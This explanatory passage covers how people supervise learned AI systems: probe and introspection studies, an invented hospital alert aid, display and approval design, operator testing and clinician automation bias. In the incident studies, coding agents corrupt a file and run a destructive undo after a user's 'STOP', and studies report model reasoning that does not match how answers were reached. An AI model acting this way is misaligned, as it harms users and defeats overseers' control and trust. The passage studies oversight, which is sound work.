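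In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations for one of nine numbered sentences, then compared how often the model and a probe identified the sentence on the same trials. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time and the model 11.1 percent, which is chance. By the end, the probe reached 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. When they disturbed a slightly later layer of the finished model, the model's score fell to 37.7 percent.

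The high score is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Even in a network with random weights, a probe found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time, so the disturbance leaves an easily detected trace. A model that can report this trace may be unable to report anything else about its computation. All these experiments also use artificial disturbances, but a learned state like the long silence is part of the system's normal operation, so the system has nothing unusual to detect.

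The written reasoning that many language models produce before an answer is also a kind of self-report. Bajwa and Poesio cite research from 2025 showing that this reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* concludes that people should check such reasoning against measurements of the model's internals before relying on it for oversight. Some evidence suggests that these measurements are more reliable than self-reports. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe trained once and never updated detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, on all six models tested and under three kinds of change in the data, with a mean advantage of 0.100.

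### Paired tests on the hospital aid

The hospital aid produces no written reasoning and cannot answer questions, but engineers can experiment on it. In this invented example, they run a copy of the aid on stored records with a simulated clock, so that a six-hour silence passes in seconds. They choose a patient whose danger signs persist, let the aid raise its alert at eight in the evening, and dismiss the alert. The next alert comes six simulated hours later.

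They repeat the test with every time in the record moved by twelve hours, so that the alert comes at eight in the morning. The silence still lasts six hours. They then go back to the original record and add a steady arrival of laboratory results, with the same values as the patient's earlier ones, and the silence lasts ten minutes. These tests change the time of day and the arrival of results separately. The nurse could not have told which one mattered, because mornings and fresh results nearly always come together on the ward.

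The engineers must continue each test past the alert. The screen shows the same alert in every run, and the risk score might also be the same, so they would find no difference between runs if they stopped there.

With ten inputs that can each take two values, changing one at a time takes 11 tests, including the original record. This method can miss a rule that depends on a combination. Suppose the silence were long only for patients over 70 without fresh results. If the original record belonged to a 50-year-old with results arriving, changing only the age or stopping only the results would have no effect, so the engineers would have to do both. The table shows how many tests they need for each patient.

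| Inputs changed together | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11 | 21 |
| Up to two | 56 | 211 |
| Up to three | 176 | 1,351 |
| All combinations | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

If the length of the silence depends on no more than two of the ten inputs, 56 tests are enough to work out the whole rule for that patient. Repeating them for 50 patients takes 2,800 runs, which a computer can do overnight. Engineers who only want to know whether anything is wrong can run six well-chosen tests that together cover all four combinations of values for every pair of inputs. However, an unexpected result would not show which pair caused it.

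Some inputs, such as the age of the last result, have more than two values. To find the age at which the silence becomes long, the engineers can try six hours, then three or nine, and keep halving the range. If there is a single switching point between zero and twelve hours, eight tests locate it to within three minutes. If the silence changes gradually, there is no such point, and the engineers would have to plot its length across the whole range.

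The largest weakness of this search is that the list of inputs may be incomplete. Engineers who thought of a patient record only as a set of medical values would vary blood pressure and temperature but not the arrival of results. The list should include whether each value is present, when it arrived and who entered it. Grouping the aid's activations after a dismissal could suggest further candidates. An edited record can be so unlike a real one that the aid's response to it is irrelevant, so the engineers should look for real patients whose records match those that produced surprising results.

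### States without a usable description

Some states probably cannot be put into words, although these methods assume that any state they find can be. Weiss and colleagues suspected that the email network's behaviour was too complicated for any small table to represent. If an aid behaved like that, even a perfect description would be too long for a nurse to learn. A position along a direction in the model's activations is short enough to display, but a nurse who saw a low reading would not know what to do about it.

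Operators need to know only about states that change what they should do. The same test determines which states can share an indication on a display. Many internal differences also have little effect on behaviour. When X replaced activations with others from a different group, the effect on the model's output was about a hundred times smaller where the hidden states left weak signs and were hardest to recover than where they left clear ones.

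That reply is convincing about what to display, but it only partly solves the problem of searching, because engineers have to find a difference before they can judge whether it matters. It does give them a target. The control claim gives the nurse one hour to respond, so the engineers can check in every test whether the aid stayed silent for longer than that while the danger signs persisted, and ignore differences that never change the answer. The nurse doesn't need to know why a silence is long, because a message such as "No alerts for this patient until 2 a.m." is enough to act on.

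If a state matters but engineers can neither describe nor detect it, the hospital can still choose an action that is right in every state. For example, nurses could check a patient every hour after any dismissal. If a nurse dismissed one alert for each of eight patients and then checked each of them hourly for six hours, at five minutes a check, the checks would take four hours of the shift (these figures are also invented). Once the engineers find the rule, the nurse can limit the extra checks to patients without fresh results.

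### Which cockpit lessons carry over

The lessons about how operators lose track of a system, and how routine work hides the gaps in their understanding, apply unchanged to learned systems because they don't depend on whether an engineer wrote the mode or training produced it.

Some lessons, such as questioning operators about each mode or checking a display against every state, rely on a list of modes. For a learned aid, the nearest equivalent to that list is a record of tests. The record should state which inputs the engineers varied, in what combinations and for which patients; what differences they found; and what the operator should do in conditions nobody tested. A state that the tests reveal, such as the long silence, can then go into the state table and the training course like any designed mode. The record applies only to the version of the aid tested.

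Some lessons from autopilots do not carry over to learned aids. An engineer can rule out a given kind of surprise in an autopilot model by checking every state, but no practical number of tests can rule it out in a learned aid. A hospital can restrict a troublesome mode, as airlines can, only after finding it. The mode display is also less certain. In a cockpit, the mode code comes from the system that sets the mode, whereas a probe only estimates the state of a learned aid. The estimate is most likely to be wrong on unfamiliar cases, when the operator most needs it, so the display has to be designed to allow for a wrong reading.

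## Design the display, the alerts and the way to take over

Once the engineers have found the six-hour silence, somebody has to decide how to show it to the nurse on the hospital aid's screen. Comparing the machine model with the user model showed that the screen needs at least four indications, but not where they should go, how strongly they should call for attention or what the nurse can do after reading them.

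### Which changes to announce

As with states, the aid needs to announce only changes that affect what the operator should do, such as the start of a six-hour silence but not the end of a ten-minute one. Each extra announcement makes the others harder to pick out. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore advise designers to give each important signal a unique look or sound, and to interrupt no more forcefully than necessary, because a forceful interruption that is wrong can badly harm performance. They rate any software that filters information as at least moderately assertive. By that measure, an aid that withholds alerts about a patient is intervening in the nurse's work even when the screen shows no alerts.

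Three of their fourteen heuristics apply directly to hidden states. A display should show the current mode, the system's behavior and goals in that mode, and what will trigger a change. It should clearly announce each change and keep the new mode permanently in view. Users should be able to predict what the system will do next and see when it has misinterpreted its surroundings, which it often cannot detect itself. For example, mud on a driverless car's sensors may make a clear road look blocked. Showing the system's output beside the data it used gives the operator a chance to notice the error.

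Jalaeian and colleagues drew the heuristics from 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners tried them. They have not tested whether operators perform better with displays that follow the heuristics.

With AI agents, designers cannot list the important changes in advance. For example, an agent that analyses data may drop incomplete records, which changes the population the result describes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026) tested whether language models could pick out such choices for the user. They took 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something, and gave each model only the record up to that point. None of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even when the evidence for each action was grouped and linked. A screen that showed only the choices a model picked out would leave out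 many that users care about, so users should also be able to open the full record.

### Faults that show as an absence

*Automation*, a design standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2003, requires systems to make their failures unambiguously obvious. A design breaks this rule if a fault only removes something from the screen, as the lost glideslope did in the simulator. Something that appears or flashes can attract an operator who is looking elsewhere, but to notice a gap, the operator has to remember what belongs there and check for it at the right moment.

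A gap in alerts is also ambiguous. On the hospital screen, it may mean that the patient is stable, that the aid is in one of its silent periods or that the aid has crashed.

The FAA standard recommends that a system that runs for long periods without incident show that it is still monitoring. A green light would do this, but the light going out is not enough to warn that the aid has stopped. A fault must also trigger a new signal, such as the words "Not watching" and a sound. If the same fault could disable the whole screen, the warning must come from separate equipment.

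### Current state, cause and next action

Mode codes show a pilot the automation's current state, but the pilot has to work out what follows from it. In 2021, the NASA researcher Randall Mumaw proposed an "interpreter" display, a supplementary screen that uses simple graphics to show what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Airlines could add it to existing aircraft. Mumaw chose an add-on because the newest airliners still had much the same interfaces as before, even though a handful of earlier redesigns had reduced pilots' confusion. He blames economics, since a redesigned cockpit may need new training and a new pilot qualification, and may be harder to certify.

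NASA researchers have also tried showing pilots a forecast. The system in *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* draws the aircraft's path for the next five minutes, based on what the automation is doing and is set to do next. Without it, pilots must combine several sources to work out whether and when a mode will change. In *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020) compared two new display technologies with a flight deck modelled on the Boeing 787. They recorded eye movements and flight data as well as pilots' opinions, which matters because pilots may like a display they seldom look at.

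A forecast of what an autopilot will do can use the rules its engineers wrote, but a forecast for a learned aid can use only the rules found in testing. The display should therefore mark any case that falls outside the tests.

The display should show the cause only when the operator's response depends on it, for example, when a low risk rating is based on old blood results.

### Confidence scores and explanations

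A confidence score takes up little space on the display and affects how confident people are in their own decisions, but it may not improve those decisions. In an experiment with about 200 participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's stated certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Adding an explanation made no difference to their confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which showing the score brought people's trust closer to the system's real performance but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it.

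People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) repeatedly predicted from the score alone whether an AI's answer was correct. Their predictions improved even when a high score meant the answer was more likely to be wrong. But this learning takes many cases with quick feedback. A nurse may never find out whether a dismissed alert was true, and an update can change what the score means.

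*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) suggests showing how well a system does on each type of task and flagging types on which judges often rate two systems as equal. Gu has not tested this with operators, and the underlying data record which answer people preferred, which may not be the correct one.

Explanations take time to read and often raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate than they were after seeing the prediction alone. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians likewise became significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate,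 though a study this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 percent. The time of the last blood test is this kind of evidence because a nurse can check it at a glance.

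### Forecasts of what an action will do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a display that forecasts an action's consequences. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The display shows what the file contains and where it would go, links this to the recorded steps, and repeats the user's original instruction.

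Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
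| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last two displays contained the same facts. After adjustment, the forecast display did 7.9 percentage points better, but this difference was uncertain (95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). The forecast did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

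The forecasts in this experiment were also correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that has to find the consequences, it detected 89.2 percent of violations. An operator who came to rely on the summary would probably miss most of the rest. Even so, this experiment supports showing a forecast more strongly than the other studies support showing a confidence score alone. Compared with a short description, the forecast about doubled the time per decision and greatly increased workload.

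### Prompts that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that, in single decisions, such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it cites another study, of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three versions of such a step failed, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the small study of clinicians, those who decided first trusted the AI about as much as those who saw its advice first.

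In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the five contained an error. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group with no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively without adding mental load. In their adjusted analysis, however, the odds of judging a draft correctly were 55 percent lower with that prompt than with none. This evidence does not justify adding such a step to every hospital alert.

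### When to interrupt

The FAA standard advises against interrupting the operator during heavy workload or at critical moments, and suggests blocking some cockpit messages during takeoff and landing. It also says a failure warning should come early enough for the operator to adjust to the extra work. While a nurse is resuscitating a patient, a message about a routine change can wait, but a warning that the aid has stopped monitoring another patient can be delayed only briefly.

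Frequent interruptions also lose their effect. People who see too many requests tend to approve them without examining them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of requests to run a command or take a similar step. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

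An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People refused only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have stopped 943. These are the maker's own figures, published to support a product change, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but points out that the automatic check missed 11 percent.

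Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. One likely reason is that half of their requests were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Dangerous requests are usually rare for real operators too, so experiments with frequent errors probably make supervision look better than it is.

Fatigue is not the only reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information (some reports involved both). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on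 one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests also show whether the user can undo the action, and warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines more than trust.

One remedy is to request fewer approvals, each covering a larger decision. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, so they seem to read them. However, they may have rejected many plans over taste, and approving a plan does not cover what the agent does when a step fails. Operators can also approve fewer actions and watch the agent more. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

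### What the operator gets back

An operator who interrupts a system needs to know what it has already done and what it is still doing. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied what happens when this information is missing. Yan used public reports about the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to reconstruct 30 incidents in which an agent or a control behaved in a way the user had not expected.

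In 17 of the incidents, a control existed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user had put safety rules in a project folder, where the documentation said they would apply. The rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool, and in its automatic mode the agent tended to use a different method. The agent corrupted a file, and the damage reached the backups before the user noticed. In five other incidents, the user relied on a written instruction as though software enforced it, and in five more, the user did not know that the agent could do what it did. Only three involved the failure of a control that the user had understood correctly.

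Users noticed 16 of the problems only after damage had occurred, nine during the action and five between the action and any further effects. When they tried to intervene, they contained the problem fully in six cases and partly in eight. One user typed "STOP" after the agent began making unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work.

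These counts do not measure how common such failures are. Yan chose well-documented incidents from 1,161 candidates, coded them all alone and did not run a planned consistency check. Several incidents shared the same technical fault, and Yan was still finding new kinds of failure in the last reports. No user noticed a problem before the action began, but this was almost inevitable because Yan included only incidents with real consequences. The 17 cases are useful as examples of how a working control can mislead its user.

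From them Yan derives three design requirements, which nobody has yet tested:

- Show where a permission applies, including which part of the system enforces it and what can bypass it.
- Make the result of stopping visible, so that the user can tell completed actions from cancelled ones.
- State which state a recovery restores, and what the system will repeat if the user presses "Continue".

The same requirements apply to a handover between people. On the Lion Air flight, the first officer took the controls without learning how much the captain had been using the trim switch. A person taking over also needs time to do the work. Jalaeian and colleagues say that people should be able to manage the task without fully using the automation, since otherwise they are held responsible for actions they cannot control.

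### A new screen for the hospital aid

The redesign below and all its figures are invented. A nurse with eight patients dismisses eight alerts in a night, and four of those dismissals silence further alerts for a long time.

| What the screen adds | When the nurse attends to it | Time per night |
|---|---|---|
| Under the dismiss button: "Next alert possible in 10 minutes" or "No alerts until 2 a.m." | 8 alerts, 3 seconds each | 24 seconds |
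| Beside each patient's name: "Watching" or "No alerts until 2 a.m." | 30 looks at the list, 3 seconds each | 90 seconds |
| Beside each risk rating: the time of the latest results | 40 readings, 1 second each | 40 seconds |
| An hourly tone for each patient in a long silence | 24 tones, 10 seconds each | 4 minutes |
| "Not watching" and an alarm if the aid stops | Only during a fault | None on most nights |

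The first two rows supply the four indications, with "Watching" also covering the short silence.

The three written indications take about two and a half minutes a night. The tones take longer and interrupt other work 24 times, so the hospital could combine them into one reminder an hour for all silenced patients. The 24 checks take far longer, two hours at five minutes each, and no change to the screen can reduce that time.

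The nurse also needs a "Watch again" button that ends a silence early. After the nurse presses it, the screen should confirm that monitoring has resumed and show any danger signs that arose during the silence. If the aid restarts overnight, the screen should show which silences are still active.

All of this relies on a rule that the engineers inferred from tests. For a kind of patient they did not test, the screen should show "Aid may be silent: check every hour". This is safer because a mistaken "Watching" could leave the patient without attention for hours, while a mistaken warning only leads the nurse to make an unnecessary check.

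The supplier could instead limit every silence to 30 minutes, which would remove the need for the hourly checks and most of the new indications. If a patient's danger signs persisted for six hours, nurses would then receive 12 alerts and spend an hour on checks, compared with half an hour under the first design. If the signs cleared, no checks would be needed. The limit would therefore save time if the signs persisted in fewer than half of the silenced patients, but it would also give nurses more false alerts to dismiss by habit. The hospital would have to watch nurses use both versions before choosing.

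## Test with operators whether they notice and respond

The invented hospital can choose between two designs, one that announces each long silence and one that limits every silence to 30 minutes. Its engineers can show on paper that the first design gives a nurse the necessary information, but they need a test with nurses to find out whether nurses notice it on a busy shift and act in time.

### A test that operators can fail

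Before the first session, the hospital should write down which result would count against its control claim. That claim is that a nurse will call the doctor within an hour when a patient gets worse while the aid is silent. Nurses who can detect this will call more often about patients who are getting worse than about stable ones. If they call equally often about both, the supervision is not working, even if they answered every alert.

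In an invented test of the first design, 30 nurses with a month's experience of the new screen each work an evening shift on a simulated ward with eight patients. They know they are in a study but not what it is about. They also give out medicines, answer the telephone and admit a new patient. The aid raises alerts for two patients whose vital signs are normal, and the nurse rightly dismisses both. The aid then raises no more alerts for either patient for six hours. One of them later gets worse and the other stays stable. Another 30 nurses work the same shift with the old screen for comparison.

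The test copies the method of Sarter and Woods, who gave pilots unannounced problems during a realistic flight. Sarter and Woods hold that participants must know the field and have had extensive practice, and that the tasks and equipment must resemble the real ones. The test should include the nurses' other duties because these compete for their attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same demand on users of AI agents, who have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe.

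The researchers can test what nurses understand by stopping the simulation, hiding the screen and asking questions, a method called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. On the ward, the questions might be "For which patients could the aid raise an alert now?" and "When could it next raise one for the patient in bed four?" *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises that each question should be relevant and clear and have a definite right answer, and that the stops should come at random times. Researchers can also ask questions while the nurses work, which avoids the stops but adds to the workload.

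*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 such tools using 14 earlier reviews. SAGAT had the most evidence that it measures what it is meant to, although it is awkward to use. Its questions can also reveal what is being tested, since a nurse who has just answered one about silences will start looking for them. The hospital should therefore ask the questions only after the time for a response has passed, or in separate sessions.

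Each of the four main measures can mislead if the hospital reports it alone.

| Measure | On the invented ward | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of worsening patients for whom the nurse calls the doctor within an hour | A nurse who calls about everyone scores 100% |
| False alarm rate | Share of stable patients for whom the nurse calls the doctor | A nurse who never calls scores a perfect 0% |
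| Time to notice | Minutes from the first abnormal vital signs until the nurse notices them | An average leaves out nurses who never notice |
| Correct response | Share of noticed cases in which the nurse takes the right action | It leaves out the cases nobody noticed |

For time to notice, the hospital can report how many nurses had noticed after 15, 30 and 60 minutes, counting those who never did.

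### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how ready they are to report a problem. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well they tell them apart. Response bias, or the criterion c, measures how much evidence they want before they report a problem. If H is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

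c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

z(H) is the value below which a share H of a standard normal distribution falls, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means people report a problem equally often whether or not there is one, which is the empty supervision described above. A positive c means they lean towards saying that all is well.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) provides data for an example. In the study, 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, each saw 21 fictional cases with an AI recommendation, which was deliberately wrong in 11. They rejected 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (H = 0.50) and 112 of 680 correct ones (F = 0.165). The z values are 0 and −0.98, so d′ is 0.98 and c is 0.49. The clinicians could partly tell good advice from bad, but they leaned towards accepting the AI's advice. These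 values are approximate, because they pool everyone's answers and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

The clinicians also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. A hospital that relied on a questionnaire might have concluded that the clinicians had spotted the errors.

The false alarm rate matters more when faults are rare. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong and clinicians reject advice at the same rates as in this study. Among 10,000 recommendations, they would reject 50 of the 100 wrong ones and about 1,630 of the 9,900 good ones, or about 33 good ones for every wrong one.

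### Why rare faults are harder to catch

Those rates would probably change, because people who seldom meet a problem become less likely to report one. If c rose from 0.49 to 1.5 in the example and d′ stayed the same, the clinicians would catch only 16 percent of wrong recommendations instead of 50 percent. False alarms would drop from 16.5 percent to about 2 percent, so their work would look better on most days.

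This change in the criterion is well established for people who search images for a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between tasks in which about half of the images contained a target and tasks in which 1 to 30 percent did. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95 percent interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. In one baggage-screening experiment cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate.

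These are laboratory searches, and the smaller studies found larger effects, so the average may be too high. The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, so it may be weaker on a ward, where nurses seldom get such prompt feedback. But research on automation has found similar effects. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures of an automated system when it failed more often, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

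A test in which every second recommendation is wrong will therefore probably make operators look better than they will be in service. Planting faults changes what people expect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 screens with known targets improved detection on the ordinary screens without adding false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind had been planted.

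Airports already plant targets in service by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A screener who detects one learns at once that it was artificial. A hospital could similarly plant simulated patients, but the detection rate would then hold only while the planting continued and only for faults like the planted ones. The hospital would also need to show that planting works better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

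In a one-off test, the nurse's response to the first fault is the most informative, because anyone who has caught one fault will look for more. The invented test therefore has only one worsening patient per nurse.

### How many trials are enough

If an operator's true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95 percent confidence, the hospital sets this chance to 0.05 and solves for p. For 20 trials, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9 percent, so an operator who catches all 20 faults may still miss about one in seven. One miss in 20 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 21.6 percent.

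Working backwards gives the number of trials needed to support a claim.

| Claimed miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If all 30 nurses in the invented test called the doctor in time, the result could therefore support a claim that the miss rate is below 10 percent, but not a much stronger claim. Good operators can also fail a strict test. If nurses really missed one fault in 200, half the rate that a 1 percent limit allows, they would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss.

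The hospital can't get 300 independent trials by giving ten nurses 30 faults each, because results from the same nurse are correlated. In the extreme case, some nurses understand the silence and catch every fault, while others don't and miss every one. Ten nurses then provide only ten independent results, and a perfect score from all ten is compatible with 26 percent of nurses missing every fault.

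It is also hard to run many trials while keeping faults as rare as they are in service. Suppose a nurse dismisses eight alerts a night, and after one dismissal in 100 the patient gets worse while the alert is silenced (invented figures). The nurse would meet such a case once every 12 or 13 nights, so 299 cases would take more than 3,700 nights. The hospital has to make a weaker claim, make faults more common than in service, or collect results from many wards. If it makes faults more common, it should treat the measured detection rate as a likely upper limit.

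### When clinicians get wrong advice

Recent randomised trials show how much wrong advice can harm even people who have learned to expect it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary references. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the others received recommendations that contained errors in three of the six cases.

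The group given some faulty AI advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the AI was optional and that about 70 percent of the physicians used it. Half of the advice given to the first group was sound, so the difference was probably larger on the cases where the advice was faulty. Because every physician had access to AI, the trial does not show how either group would have done without it.

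Older studies found the same weakness in systems that only classify images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

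Average accuracy can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-ray images became 13.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. Students lost twice as much from wrong advice. If the AI is usually right, overall accuracy would still rise, and a hospital that published only that figure would not learn how its staff handle the AI's errors.

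### What helped people to reject wrong advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases, again with errors in three of the AI's recommendations. Half of them also saw the AI's usual accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

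The traffic light gave the physicians some information about each case that did not come from the system they were checking. But they may simply have followed it. The trial would then show that a second automated opinion is useful, not that people became better supervisors. To find out which is true, researchers would also have to include cases in which the traffic light is wrong.

Evidence that the AI supplies can also mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

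Because the physicians had answered alone first, the researchers could calculate two rates that a test of any advisory system should include. Physicians switched to the AI's answer in 64.3 percent of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and they kept their own answer in 64.6 percent of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The second rate depended heavily on how they judged the sources. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the sources themselves, doubt about their own answer may have influenced both that judgment and whether they kept the answer.

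*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of AI advice in an experiment with 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

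Their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with a bare diagnosis. The harmful format was a list of five possible diagnoses, with which they followed a wrong first choice 80.0 percent of the time. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 percent of cases, against 75 for the bare diagnosis). An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning format, but that format had no significant advantage among cases where all three were equally right or wrong. The safest conclusion is that a list of options can discourage people from looking beyond it.

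The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who opened information showing the automation was wrong and still made the error.

In the more successful cases, people had some basis for judging the particular advice, such as their own answer or an independent rating. A nurse has such a basis while the aid is silent if they check the patient's vital signs and not just the aid's screen.

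### People with AI compared with AI alone

The largest summary of this research is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. A 2024 analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, with small checks by the researchers, so some entries may be wrong. The pattern is more credible because the two analyses agree and used almost entirely separate sets of studies.

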